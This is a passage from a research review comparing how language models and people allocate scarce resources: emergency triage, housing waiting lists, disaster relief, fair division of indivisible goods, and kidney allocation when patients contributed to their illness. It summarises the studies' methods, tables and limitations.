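More recent tests concern ordinary emergency care, where patients who may need urgent treatment compete for the emergency department's limited capacity. A triage score combines a model's estimate of how likely an emergency is with how it weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by asking each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. If missing an emergency is *c* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the model should refer the patient whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% when the mistakes are equally bad and about 17% when a missed emergency is five times as bad.

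GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% of clear emergencies, but unnecessarily referred 12% to 28% of the other patients. Without instructions about priorities, the weight given to missed emergencies varied widely between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model. When Yamin and colleagues stated a value of *c* in the prompt, GPT-5.4 followed it closely, while Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough. Many apparent medical errors may therefore be value judgments that nobody specified, so the older commercial models' tendency to give patients too much is weak evidence about their medical skill.

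The answer format also affects how urgent models judge a case to be. *AcuityBench* (2026) compared a question-and-answer format with ordinary conversation on cases with a clear correct level of urgency. In conversation, all 12 models overstated urgency less often and understated it more often. Claude Opus 4.7's rate of understatement rose from 7% to 25%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 9% to 18%.

Agreement with triage staff can also be low. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five models, and the most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human triage level exactly in only 44% of cases. It put 1.6% of patients in the most urgent level, compared with 16.8% in the human record. Most of its errors on the most urgent patients placed them one level lower. The paper also found that changing a patient's gender could change the assigned level.

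### Ten pairs of households

In 2022, Kube and colleagues recruited 458 lay people online to act as caseworkers. Each participant saw ten pairs of households based on records from St. Louis and chose which household in each pair should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term program, and which should get emergency shelter. The profiles listed facts such as family size, income and disability, and some participants also saw a computer's prediction of whether each household would return to homeless services within two years.

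Pokharel and colleagues gave the same ten pairs to eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and asked about each pair ten times under each of four conditions:

- **Household data only.** The model saw no prediction of risk.
- **Prediction only.** The model saw whether each household's risk was low, medium or high, and no other facts.
- **Prediction first.** The model made its own prediction from the household data before choosing.
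- **Data and prediction.** The model saw the facts and the computer's prediction together.

They summarized the choices in an outcome score, the percentage that favored the household with the lower risk of returning. A model that always chose the more vulnerable household would score 0.

When the models saw only household data, they usually gave the same answer each time they saw a particular pair, but they favored the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the less vulnerable one in others. Lay people had shown a similar pattern. When they saw only the prediction, both people and models became consistent across pairs. GPT-3.5 scored 6, almost always choosing the more vulnerable household, while the other seven models leaned toward the household with the lower risk. When given both kinds of information, most models moved toward their prediction-only scores.

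Making predictions first had led about a third of the human participants to switch from favoring vulnerable households to favoring those with better prospects, but it hardly changed the models' choices.

Pokharel and colleagues conclude that models behave much as lay people do. The pattern of choices across conditions is similar, but this does not amount to a majority match or a distribution match. A high outcome score also does not show that a model was selecting for the greatest benefit. In the example at the start of this section, a model that always picked the household with the lowest risk would choose household 3, which would gain least. Researchers would have to vary how much the program reduces each household's risk to test whether benefit affects a model's choices, and labels of low, medium and high are too coarse for that.

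### Ranking real households

A caseworker needs a full waiting list, which takes more than ten separate choices. To build one, Pokharel and colleagues used confidential questionnaires from households that St. Louis services assessed between 2021 and 2024. They kept the data private by running the models on their own computers, which limited them to two small, older models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households, or roughly 21,000 pairs for the single adults. An algorithm then combined the answers into a ranking that placed a household higher if it won many comparisons, especially against others that won often.

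They repeated the whole process to see whether each model would produce the same list twice. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Group | Households | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

With correlations this low, a household near the top of one list could easily be near the bottom of the other. Living in a car raised a family's position in one of the two Llama rankings and lowered it in the other. Unanswered questions were among the strongest influences on both models' rankings.

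The rankings were also nearly unrelated to the official ones. Their correlations with VI-SPDAT scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22, and their correlations with a second local score, based on medical frailty, were similarly close to zero. Given the criticism of the VI-SPDAT, disagreeing with these scores is not necessarily a mistake, but a ranking that changes so much from run to run cannot be a better measure of need.

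Finally, the researchers checked how well each ranking predicted which households received intensive housing help. They measured the chance that a ranking placed a household that got help above one that did not, which is 50% for a random list. For single adults it was 69% with the VI-SPDAT, about 62% with Llama and just over 51% with DeepSeek. For families and young people, every ranking, including the official ones, was between 50% and 57%. Caseworkers' decisions depend partly on which housing is free that week, so no ranking of need could predict them very well.

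### Contradictions within a ranking

A list can be unreliable even if a model produces the same one every time. Suppose a model puts household A before B, B before C, and C before A. Any order of the three contradicts at least one of its answers. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, called this a circular triad and counted how often it occurs. A model choosing at random would contradict itself in 25% of triads, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular.

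Pokharel and colleagues used the same St. Louis households and added 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. The models were again small: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason before answering. The paper reports a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no contradictions and 0 when there are as many as possible. The table shows this as the share of triads that were circular. It also shows the agreement between two runs, where 1 means that both gave the same order.

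| Group | Circular triads: Llama | Circular triads: DeepSeek | Circular triads: Qwen | Agreement between runs, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 0.89 to 0.92 |
| Families | 3.4% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 0.88 to 0.93 |
| Emergency patients | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.89 to 0.90 |

For single adults, Llama's judgments were contradictory in 1.8% of triads and DeepSeek's in 4.1%. These rates are far below chance, but a list of 325 people contains more than 5.6 million triads, so a rate of 1.8% means about 100,000 contradictions. A person's place on the list therefore depends partly on how the ranking algorithm resolves these contradictions.

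Llama's answers contradicted each other least in every group, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. Making more comparisons brings repeated rankings into closer agreement but does not remove the contradictions. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend testing every pair in a small sample of cases to see how often a model's answers contradict each other before running a full ranking.

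They also found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as they added households, and they contrast this with a standard model in which it would shrink. The contrast is less informative than it looks, because they built the smaller lists by drawing households at random from the full one. Three households drawn at random from a smaller list are also a random three from the full list, so the expected share of circular triads is the same at every size, whatever causes them.

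The most striking change from the 2025 study is that Llama 3 8B ranked households much more consistently from run to run. In 2025 its rankings of the same households were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.25. In 2026 its agreement was between 0.88 and 0.92, on a measure that usually gives lower values for the same data. The model was the same, but Pokharel and colleagues had refined the prompt to make its answers more consistent, in part by defining vulnerability and asking for a short explanation. The earlier instability was therefore largely due to the prompt, although it is unclear how much each change helped.

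The new definition calls a household more vulnerable if it is more likely to need services again even after receiving help, but need depends on how the household would fare without help. If two households have the same need, the definition gives priority to the one that would benefit less. A model can therefore apply this definition very consistently without prioritizing the households that need help most or those that would benefit most from it.

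We don't know whether newer models contradict themselves less often. Both studies had to keep the household data on local computers, and neither used a large model from 2026 to rank the households. The results from emergency care suggest that current models would judge individual cases better, but those results do not show that thousands of such judgments would produce a consistent ranking.

### Flood, earthquake and famine relief

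Relief agencies face the same choice on a much larger scale. According to *AllotNet* (2026), the United Nations counts 239 million people in need in its humanitarian overview for 2026 and aims to reach 135 million of them, with a core plan for only 87 million. Few experiments have asked language models to distribute relief after a flood, an earthquake or a famine, and even fewer have compared the models' answers with people's.

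*AllotNet* is a small statistical model that learns which considerations drive choices about aid. Its designers tested it on a simulated population whose preferences they had fixed in advance. This test can show that the method recovers known preferences, but not what real people prefer or whether a chatbot shares their views.

A wildfire scenario in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) comes closer to a relief decision. A city has too few buses, and the model must choose which of two zones to evacuate first, for example a public-housing area with 10 residents or a country-club district with 25. The prompt includes a claim that people in a recent survey preferred saving one group, and another version reverses the preference. This measures how much a remark about public opinion changes a model's choice, but the survey is only a line in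 the prompt, so it provides no human benchmark. Choosing the country club evacuates more people first, but residents of public housing may have fewer ways to leave on their own. The prompt does not specify whether they do, so a model that chooses the larger group has not necessarily rejected priority for the worst off.

Han and colleagues compare models with people in a disaster-relief story, but the model is one of the recipients and judges its own share. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2026) tested 20 models as outside allocators, and most favored total output over an equal distribution. However, they were distributing work to smaller language models with different abilities. The result is a poor guide to how the same models would divide relief, because a family that gets no food may starve, whereas a model that gets no work loses an opportunity.

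## Equality against total benefit when goods are divided

A relief agency with one tent, one stove and one generator for three families has to decide who gets each item, because the items can't be split. The families may also value them differently. Economists use several tests to judge such divisions, and a different division can be best under each test, even with only two people and three goods.

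### Four tests of a fair division

In an example from Hosseini and Khanna, person 1 values goods A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. Each person's benefit is the total value they place on the goods they receive. The allocator may throw goods away.

| Test | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Benefit to 1 | Benefit to 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equitable | C | A | 35 | 35 | 70 |
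| Envy-free | A | B | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Best for the worst off | A | B and C | 45 | 65 | 110 |
| Greatest total benefit | A and C | B | 80 | 40 | 120 |

As in the fruit problems, the equitable division is the one that makes benefits most equal. Here, that means giving C to person 1 and A to person 2, so that each gets a benefit of 35.

In an envy-free division, nobody prefers another person's share to their own. If person 1 gets A and person 2 gets B, neither wants to swap, because person 1 values B at only 20 and person 2 values A at only 35. But good C has to go to waste, because handing out all three goods would leave someone envious. Each person's values add up to 100, so both would need at least 50 to avoid envy. Person 1 can reach 50 only with two goods, which leaves person 2 with a single good worth at most 40.

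The division that is best for the worst-off person makes the smallest benefit as large as possible. Only one division gives both people a benefit of at least 45. The allocator achieves the greatest total by giving each good to whoever values it most.

In this example, the equitable division leaves both people worse off than the envy-free one. If the allocator then changed the envy-free division by giving C to person 2, both would be at least as well off as before. Throwing everything away would also be equal and free of envy, so neither equality nor envy-freeness is a sensible test on its own.

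The equality test compares one person's benefit with another's, while the envy-freeness test only compares the shares by each person's own values. In *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, Herreiner and Puppe found that comparisons between people's benefits had the most influence when participants bargained over such goods.

### Ten problems for students and models

For *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) surveyed 267 students at the University of Bonn in 2001. Most were studying economics, and 51 were studying law. The students chose the division they considered fairest in each of ten problems, which had two or three recipients and three to six goods. The law students were given only eight of the problems. Students acted as outside arbiters in eight of the ten problems and as one of the recipients in the other two.

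Many students were willing to waste something for equality or to avoid envy. In the first problem, one person valued A at 49 and B at 46, the second valued A at 47 and B at 48, and both valued C at 5. Giving A to the first person and B to the second, and throwing C away, produced benefits of 49 and 48, and 70.4% of students chose this. Another 23.2% gave C to the second person, making the benefits 49 and 53.

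Few of them insisted on perfect equality when an almost equal division was better for everyone. In a problem with six goods, half chose a division that gave the three people benefits of 52, 48 and 51, and only 9.3% chose one that gave each person 45.

In a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Hosseini and Khanna gave the same ten problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. They gave each model every problem 100 times. They let the model explain its answer freely, then asked it in a second prompt to restate the division in a fixed format. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed each test.

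| Respondents | Equitable | Envy-free | Best for the worst off | Greatest total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 |

The columns are not comparable, because some tests are much easier to pass than others. For example, the problem with six goods has 28 envy-free divisions but only one perfectly equal one. When each column is read separately, all four models differ most from people on equality.

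### Where people chose equality and models did not

The sixth problem shows the difference most clearly. Three people value four goods as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

These were the students' four most common answers:

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Person 3 gets | Benefits | Tests passed | People |
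|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | A and B | C | 45, 45, 45 | Equitable | 32.6% |
| A | B and C | D | 48, 60, 52 | Envy-free, best for the worst off | 28.1% |
| A | C | D | 48, 40, 52 | Envy-free | 18.4% |
| A | B | C and D | 48, 20, 97 | Greatest total benefit | 7.9% |

GPT-4o gave the perfectly equal division, the most popular choice among people, only once in 100 answers, and the other three models never gave it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often chose benefits of 48, 60 and 52, which many students also chose and which give everyone more than the equal division does. Llama chose 48, 20 and 97 in 69 of 100 answers. Compared with GPT-4o's usual choice, this gives person 2 a third as much and raises the total only from 160 to 165.

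The equal division's lead among students may also have depended on the mix of law and economics students. Among students who chose one of the three most popular divisions, 50% of the law students and 32% of the economics students chose 48, 60 and 52. With more law students in the sample, that division might have been the most popular answer, and GPT-4o and Claude would have matched it.

### Using money to even out benefits

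In the seventh problem, the allocator can achieve equality without any waste. The first person values goods A, B and C at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. The allocator also has 5 units of money, which each person values at 5 in total.

Giving A to person 1, B to person 2 and C to person 3 produces benefits of 45, 40 and 45. If person 2 then gets all the money, everyone has 45. Person 3 still envies person 1, because A is worth 50 to person 3. Giving the money to person 3 instead removes the envy but leaves benefits of 45, 40 and 50.

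Of the students, 55.1% used the money to equalize benefits and 12.7% used it to remove envy. GPT-4o equalized benefits in 8 answers out of 100, Gemini in 2, and Claude and Llama in none. This disagreement with the students is harder to excuse than the one in the sixth problem, because the equal division is also the best one for the worst off and its total benefit of 135 is close to the maximum of 140.

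Hosseini and Khanna added a simpler problem, with two goods and 50 units of money to divide between two people. Both people value one good at 60 and the other at 40. Giving 15 units of money to the person with the better good and 35 to the other leaves each with a total value of 75. Every model except GPT-4o tended to split the money equally, which looks fair if one ignores the goods but leaves one person with 85 and the other with 65.

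Adding money also changed how people thought the goods should be divided. Herreiner and Puppe's eighth problem has the same structure as the sixth, with 7 units of money added. The goods division that gives 48, 60 and 52 before any money was now more popular than the equal one, by 32.2% to 22.5%. The money was not enough to make the three totals equal, but most students who chose this division used it to reduce the inequality.

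### Choosing from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna then asked the models to pick the fairest of four or five finished divisions in each of five problems, including the two-person example. The options were mostly the students' most common answers.

GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in all but the seventh. In the sixth problem, both chose it more than 80% of the time, although they had almost never constructed it themselves. Gemini and Llama hardly changed. They chose the equal division in less than 2% of answers overall, and Gemini most often chose the division with the greatest total in every problem.

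Another menu had no equal option. The difference between the best-off and worst-off person ranged from 20 to 72 across the options, and the most unequal option also had the greatest total. GPT-4o chose the least unequal option in 89% of answers and Claude in 73%, while Gemini chose the most unequal option in 93% and Llama in 73%.

With the menu, GPT-4o and Claude went from favoring equality less than people did to favoring it far more. In the problem with six goods, both chose the equal division more than 80% of the time, compared with 9.3% of students. But the students had constructed their own divisions, so a fair comparison would require giving people the menu too.

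Telling the models how many people had chosen each option changed some of these results. GPT-4o chose the equal division significantly less often in the six-good problem. The other three models' most common answers changed in the second and sixth problems.

### Why the models rarely constructed equal divisions

One possible explanation is that the models could not find the equal divisions. In the sixth problem, each of the four goods can go to one of three people or be thrown away, which makes 256 possible divisions. Only one gives all three people an equal benefit greater than zero. By contrast, an allocator can find the greatest total by looking at one good at a time.

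Hosseini and Khanna tested this by telling the models exactly what to find instead of asking for a fair division. When the task was to give everyone the same benefit, GPT-4o succeeded in 3% to 37% of answers, depending on the problem, and no other model exceeded 12% on any problem. When the task was to maximize the total in the two-person example, every model succeeded at least 88% of the time. In their explanations, the models also compared values incorrectly and misused definitions. A model may therefore fail to find an equal division even if it would rate that division the fairest.

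With a worked example in the prompt, Claude's share of equal answers rose to 44% and GPT-4o's to 28% in the second problem, where the equal division is also best for the worst off. Neither model improved significantly in the sixth problem, where the equal division is not best for the worst off.

The models' explanations also show that they often took a shortcut, handing out goods one by one to people who valued them highly. In the two-person example, giving each good to whoever values it most produces benefits of 80 and 40, the greatest total. Giving each person their favorite good produces 45 and 40, which is envy-free but leaves good C unassigned. Neither procedure produces the equal division. Herreiner and Puppe's students described similar procedures, but they nearly always started by giving each person their favorite good rather than by asking who valued each good most. Claude also often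 started with people's favorites, then threw away what was left, which helps explain why it gave more envy-free divisions than people did.

The models more often took the shortcut of giving each good to whoever valued it most when Hosseini and Khanna asked them to answer immediately in a fixed format, with one entry for each good. The most common answer changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude.

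Gemini and Llama chose very unequal divisions from a menu, which difficulty with the search does not explain. Those choices are better evidence that the two models gave more weight to total benefit, although misreading the options could have contributed. When the prompt did not mention fairness and asked for the "most desirable" division or simply "an allocation", all four models most often gave the division with the greatest total benefit in each of the three problems without money that Hosseini and Khanna used for this test. Asking for fairness moved them away from that default, but GPT-4o and Claude seem to have lacked a reliable way to construct the equal division they would choose from a menu.

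### Personas and a stake in the outcome

A persona is a character or set of values that a prompt tells the model to adopt. Hosseini and Khanna gave the models personas that each cared about one of the four tests. The table shows how often the answers passed the persona's test, averaged over four problems, one of which was different for the equality persona.

| Model | Equal benefits | No envy | Best for the worst off | Greatest total |
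|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 26.3% | 37.3% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 25.3% | 30.8% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.5% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.5% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 68.0% |

Claude could follow a persona almost perfectly when the goal was the greatest total, but it rarely produced equal benefits. This again suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the division. In the money problem, GPT-4o equalized benefits in 8% of answers originally, 21% with the persona, and 37% when the prompt stated equality as an objective.

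Personas can work better when the model does not have to find a particular division. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 personas with different priorities and had them play three games that pit private gain against shared interests. The priorities inferred from the models' moves broadly matched the personas, with exceptions for some models, games and priorities. But the priorities inferred from standard tests of social preferences did not consistently predict how the models played. A persona may therefore have different effects on different kinds of allocation question.

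The models were sometimes wastefully generous when they had a stake in the outcome. The ninth problem has the same structure as the sixth but makes the allocator one of the recipients. When deciding for others, Claude usually gave the person in that position a benefit of 60. When it was the recipient, it took only 40 in 88 of 100 answers, throwing away a good that was worth 20 to it and at most 4 to anyone else. Gemini did this every time, compared with 17.6% of students.

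The change of role may not be the whole cause, because the ninth problem also lists the goods and people in a different order and uses slightly different values. Just reordering the people in the second problem reduced the share of Claude's most common answer by 73 percentage points. When Hosseini and Khanna changed only the role in that problem, GPT-4o's most common answer as person 3 gave that person a benefit of 52, up from 43. But Gemini's most common answer as person 2 gave that person a benefit of 48, down from 93.

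### Tens of thousands of random problems

Ten carefully designed problems may not be typical. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) used tens of thousands of randomly generated problems, usually with 15 goods to divide among five people. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, again all from 2024, to divide the goods fairly, without defining fairness.

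Their main measure of fairness is envy-freeness up to one good, which allows one person to envy another only if ignoring one of the other person's goods would remove the envy. This test is lenient enough that even the division with the greatest total passes it in the two-person example. Person 2 gets B, which they value at 40, and values the other person's A and C at 60 together, but C alone at only 25.

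A score of 100% means the division passes. A score of 35% means someone values their own share at 35% of another person's share, even after ignoring the most valuable good in the other person's share. Cookson and colleagues compared the models with an algorithm that maximizes the product of everyone's benefits and therefore avoids leaving anyone with almost nothing.

| Allocator | Average fairness score | Share of the greatest possible total |
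|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Algorithm | 100% | 86% |

The models' divisions had totals only 6 to 8 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, but scored far lower on fairness. The conflict between fairness and total benefit grew when some people valued everything more highly, because maximizing the total then requires giving them most of the goods. The models' fairness scores fell rapidly while their totals stayed high, and the algorithm showed the opposite pattern. Treating higher stated values as larger gains is itself a moral assumption, since people could get more simply by exaggerating.

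The models were noticeably fairer on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods. Each user's values on the site add up to 1,000, so nobody can gain by reporting higher values for everything. This does not fully explain the improvement, because the models did worse on random problems in which everyone's values also had the same total. The models also divided goods more evenly when there were exactly as many goods as people, tending to give each person one good even if another division had a higher total benefit.

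Cookson and colleagues did not ask people to solve the same problems, so these results do not show that people would have disagreed with the models. They also told the models to return only a list of who gets each good, with no reasoning. Hosseini and Khanna had found that a similar format encouraged the item-by-item shortcut, so the format may explain some of the emphasis on total benefit. Listing everyone's values for one good at a time, which makes the shortcut easier, slightly raised the totals for Claude and Gemini.

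The models behaved almost identically whether they were dividing objects among people, heirlooms among siblings after a parent's death, or machines among teams in a company. But each description was only one line long and gave no reason to treat siblings differently from teams. Cookson and colleagues suggest that a history of family rivalry might have changed the answers.

Describing the goal more precisely had a larger effect. Defining envy-freeness up to one good in the prompt, while still calling it fairness, made the divisions somewhat fairer, but the scores still fell as some people's values rose above others'. Cookson and colleagues then presented the same condition as a pure mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or the allocation of goods. GPT-4o and Gemini kept their fairness scores steady as the differences grew, while Claude continued to favor total benefit. So the earlier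 failure of GPT-4o and Gemini came partly from how they interpreted a fair allocation, not just from an inability to satisfy the condition.

In *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier version of the work with different random problems, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah also found that the more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat smaller models from the same companies on both fairness and total benefit when there were many goods. They left out OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, because of the cost.

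### Evidence from newer models

None of these experiments shows how models from 2025 or 2026 would answer the ten problems. A model that reasons at length should be much better at searching 256 divisions. If it shared GPT-4o's preferences, it might construct the equal divisions that GPT-4o could pick from a menu but not construct itself, though better arithmetic would make little difference if it shared Gemini 1.5 Pro's preferences. Han and colleagues tested the much newer GPT-5.6-Terra, but they asked it to judge its own share of goods rather than divide goods among others.

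*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) provides the closest evidence on newer outside allocators. In this test, models assigned tasks to 12 smaller language models. Equality was scored from 0, when one recipient gets every task, to 1, when all get the same number. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 0.42, the lowest of the 20 models, while random assignment scored 0.82.

The models produced little total benefit in return for such inequality. The efficiency score, which measures successful work relative to its cost, was 44 for GPT-5 and at most 69 for any model. A simple rule that favored the recipients with the best records scored 122. The models' unequal allocations are therefore weak evidence that they were good at maximizing total benefit, even if that was their aim.

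The effect of reasoning is also unclear. Limiting the length of the models' answers made them favor output over equality even more, which suggests that room to reason leads to more equal allocations. But GPT-5, which had a high reasoning setting, allocated the least equally of all.

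## Merit and blame when patients contributed to their illness

Merit can be a reason to raise patients' priority for a past contribution or to lower it because they are to blame for their illness. A hospital could accept one reason and reject the other, for example by favoring past donors without penalizing drinkers. Most tests of language models concern blame.

### Responsibility for a habit, an illness and a lost transplant

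A smoker whose kidneys fail may be responsible for smoking but not for the kidney failure, if they had no way of knowing the risk. Even a smoker who is responsible for both may not be responsible for missing out on a transplant, since the hospital chose to hold smoking against patients. Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?*, asked 188 people recruited online about all three kinds of responsibility.

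In the vignettes, patients A and B both need a kidney and only one is available. The operation almost always succeeds, and the patient who misses out will probably die within a year. The patients are alike except that B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats unhealthily. A gets the kidney because of B's habit. In one version B gives up the habit after the diagnosis, and in the other B continues.

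In 2026, Hosseini and colleagues put the same questions to 12 models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran seven models both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations, 8 with reasoning and 11 without. The table shows the average responsibility ratings, on a scale from 1 (definitely not responsible) to 5 (definitely responsible), and how far they fell when B gave up the habit.

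| B is responsible for | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning | Fall if B stopped: people | Fall if B stopped: all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The average rating of B's responsibility for the habit across all models was 4.43, almost exactly the human figure. Models without reasoning held B less responsible for the illness and the lost transplant than people did.

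People and models both held B less responsible if B gave up the habit after the diagnosis, mostly when asked about losing the transplant. Stopping then can't change what caused the illness, but Chan and colleagues point out that the diagnosis gives patients a new opportunity to stop, and they can be responsible for not taking it. When B was a heavy drinker, 75% of people held B responsible for losing the transplant if B kept drinking, and 52% did if B stopped.

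### Choosing who gets the kidney

Chan and colleagues then asked 445 other people to choose between giving the kidney to A, giving it to B and deciding at random. In every scenario this time, B had given up the habit, was unlikely to relapse, and had the same life expectancy and prospects of recovery as A. These details remove the usual medical reasons for preferring A, leaving B's past as the only reason to do so.

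People gave the kidney to A in 67.6% of answers, to B in 3.2%, and chose a random draw in the rest. Models with reasoning chose A in only 9.4% of answers and models without it in 24.7%. When they didn't choose A, both groups chose a random draw most of the time. Most configurations therefore fail to match the majority human choice. The overall distribution of answers also matches poorly, with the share choosing A 58 percentage points below the human share for models with reasoning and 43 points below it for the others.

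The models also rated deciding on the basis of B's habit as more unfair than people did, with an average of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.9 for people. The human average is close to neutral only because people disagreed widely.

Hosseini and colleagues call this combination a judgment-consequence gap, because the models judge patients' responsibility much as people do, but those judgments do not affect who gets the kidney. Random draws are much rarer in the kidney choices that Dickerson and colleagues tested, where patients differed in features such as age that the models used to choose between them.

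Both the human majority and the models' preference for chance depend partly on how researchers ask the question. *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility* found that responsibility seemed more relevant in detailed cases where one patient's gain was another's loss. The 67.6% majority is therefore weak evidence that people would support a general policy against smokers. The models answered many similar cases in a row in each session. When Hosseini and colleagues asked every question in a separate conversation, the share of answers choosing chance fell from 83% to 64%, and the shares choosing A and B both rose. The models may have been partly repeating their earlier answers, though chance was still the most common choice.

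The experiment also leaves out the case in which blame should matter most, a choice between A and someone who still smokes. The researchers asked people and models who should get the kidney only when B had stopped smoking.

### What the patient knew

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* describes a standard philosophical view that people are responsible for an illness if they knew their behavior could cause it and could control that behavior. Chan and colleagues varied what the patients knew. They told one group of participants that both patients had known about the risk to their kidneys. In a second version, the patients did not know but could easily have found out, and in a third they had no easy way of finding out. The table compares the first and third versions, with ratings from 1 to 7.

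| Judgment | People, B knew | People, B could not easily know | Models, B knew | Models, B could not easily know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the habit | 5.95 | 5.93 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| B is responsible for the kidney failure | 5.39 | 4.98 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Losing the kidney is B's own fault | 5.17 | 4.57 | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Deciding by the habit is unfair | 3.81 | 3.96 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
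| A should get the kidney | 71% | 62% | 24% | 8% |

The gap shows most clearly in cases where B knew the risk. People and models rated B's responsibility for the habit and the illness fairly similarly, but people were about three times as likely as models to give A the kidney.

When B could not easily have known that the habit was harmful, the models' ratings of B's responsibility fell much further than people's did, even for the habit itself. The drop for the habit is strange, because someone who has never heard that smoking harms the kidneys still chooses to smoke. People rated responsibility for the habit the same whether or not B could easily have known. The models seem to have confused responsibility for the habit with responsibility for the harm, so their near-perfect agreement with people in the earlier experiment may hold only when the patient's knowledge isn't in question.

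Chan and colleagues found that B's knowledge of the risk significantly affected how much people considered B at fault and who got the kidney, but not ratings of unfairness or of responsibility for the habit. Hosseini and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues found no significant differences, and describe human judgments as largely unaffected by knowledge, but this is true only of unfairness and responsibility. People considered B less at fault whenever B had not known the risk. When allocating the kidney, though, they treated a patient who could easily have found out (70% chose A) almost the same as one who knew (71%). Like people allocating the kidney, the models made little distinction between these two patients.

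The design probably exaggerates the difference in sensitivity between people and models. Each person read about only one level of knowledge, while the models saw all the levels in the same session, which makes the contrast between levels more obvious. The design does not explain the whole difference, because the models still held uninformed patients much less responsible when each question was asked in a separate conversation.

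Hosseini and colleagues report that models are much less willing to say that losing the kidney is B's fault than that B is responsible for it. Knowledge may also explain this finding, because the question about fault came with the vignettes about knowledge, and in many of these B did not know the risk. When B had stopped, the models' average for responsibility was 2.92 out of 5, or 48% of the way up the scale. When B had stopped and knew the risk, their average for fault was 3.82 out of 7, or 47% of the way up. Asking about fault instead of responsibility therefore seems to have made little difference to the models' answers, although people assigned more fault than the models did in every version.

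Hosseini and colleagues added versions in which someone had wrongly told the patients that the habit was safe for their kidneys. The models treated a misinformed B almost the same as one who could not easily have known the risk. The source of the bad advice, whether another person, an AI agent or an unspecified third party, made little difference. There are no human answers for these versions, so we don't know whether people would be equally forgiving of someone who had trusted a chatbot.

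Neither study varied control, the other condition for responsibility, but Chan and colleagues asked participants how much control they thought patients had over such habits. Participants who thought patients had more control considered it less unfair to take the habit into account, while what they had read about patients' knowledge made no significant difference to this judgment. A vignette about a patient struggling with addiction might therefore change people's answers more than one about an uninformed patient, and would be worth testing on models.

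### Written reasoning and the models that differed

The seven models that ran both with and without reasoning give the best evidence on its effect, because the full groups contain different models. Llama 4 Scout, for example, ran only without reasoning and chose A almost every time. It accounts for about 9 of the 24.7 percentage points in the average for models without reasoning.

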